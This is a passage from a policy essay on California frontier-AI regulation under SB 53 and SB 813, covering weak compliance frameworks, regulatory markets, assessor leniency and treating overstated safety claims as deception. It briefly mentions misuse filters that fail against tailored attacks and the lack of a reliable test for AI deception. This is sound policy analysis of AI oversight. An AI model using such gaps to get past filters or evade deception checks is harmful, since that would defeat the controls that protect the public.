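Gallagher objects that audits won't help if the standards behind them demand little. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied with its Frontier Compliance Framework because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. She contrasts this with American accounting, where listed companies follow rules written by an independent non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which a federal regulator oversees.

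Gillian Hadfield, a law and AI scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a variation called regulatory markets. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum risk of catastrophe, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods for achieving them. Hadfield was also one of the four experts who advised on California's November recommendations. The state already has part of what this system would need, because SB 813, another law signed in September 2026, sets up a way to certify independent organisations that assess AI models for risk.

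Common standards would do more than any other response to remove the advantage of vague frameworks, because a company could no longer gain by choosing wording that is easy to comply with. They could also change faster than a statute.

Competition between private assessors could make them more lenient if developers choose who assesses them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed. The government can reduce this danger by assigning assessors to companies, or by withdrawing the license of any assessor whose approved models keep causing incidents. The threat of losing a license is weaker when the harm is a rare catastrophe, because a lenient assessor might operate for years before anything went wrong.

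A lack of expertise is harder to fix. The people who know most about securing frontier models mostly work for the developers, so an outside body would have to hire them or rely on their advice. It also cannot standardize a test that nobody has invented, such as a reliable test for deception. It should probably begin with access controls, incident logs and tests of filters.

### Treating overclaims as deception

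A regulator can act against misleading claims without deciding which controls a company needs. Suppose a company's filter stops every standard attack but fails against most tailored ones, and the company publishes only its score on the standard attacks. The Attorney General would have to prove that the company misled the public, but not decide what the right figure is. SB 53 and the unfair competition law both already allow such a case.

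Regulators could get evidence from inside companies. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they reasonably believe their company has broken the law and report it to the Attorney General. Companies may redact sensitive details from their published documents, but they must keep the full versions for five years.

The good-faith exception protects companies that sincerely overestimate their controls, which may be the most common case. For example, the team that approved the Nimrod safety case apparently believed in it. But the exception covers only reasonable beliefs, so a company that never tested its filter might lose the protection even if it was sincere. Courts would have to decide how much testing is enough, and they would look to industry practice, which the companies largely set.

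Companies might also respond by saying less. A company that writes "Our filter blocks 98% of weapons requests in our monthly test" could face a legal claim if the test was flawed, so it might instead write "we take misuse seriously," which carries no such risk. Enforcing frameworks creates the same incentive. The remedy in both cases is to require companies by law to publish the test and its result, so that they can't avoid liability by leaving them out.

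The order of reform is fairly important. California can pursue clear deception now, but if it does so for long without a rule on minimum content, companies will learn to publish less. The legislature could add that rule and a requirement to label goals in a single amendment to SB 53, since both concern the form of a framework and neither needs new science. It could also require a company to publish any weaker version of its framework before relying on it, which would close the 30-day gap. Outside standards will take longer, and the first ones should cover controls that companies already know how to run.
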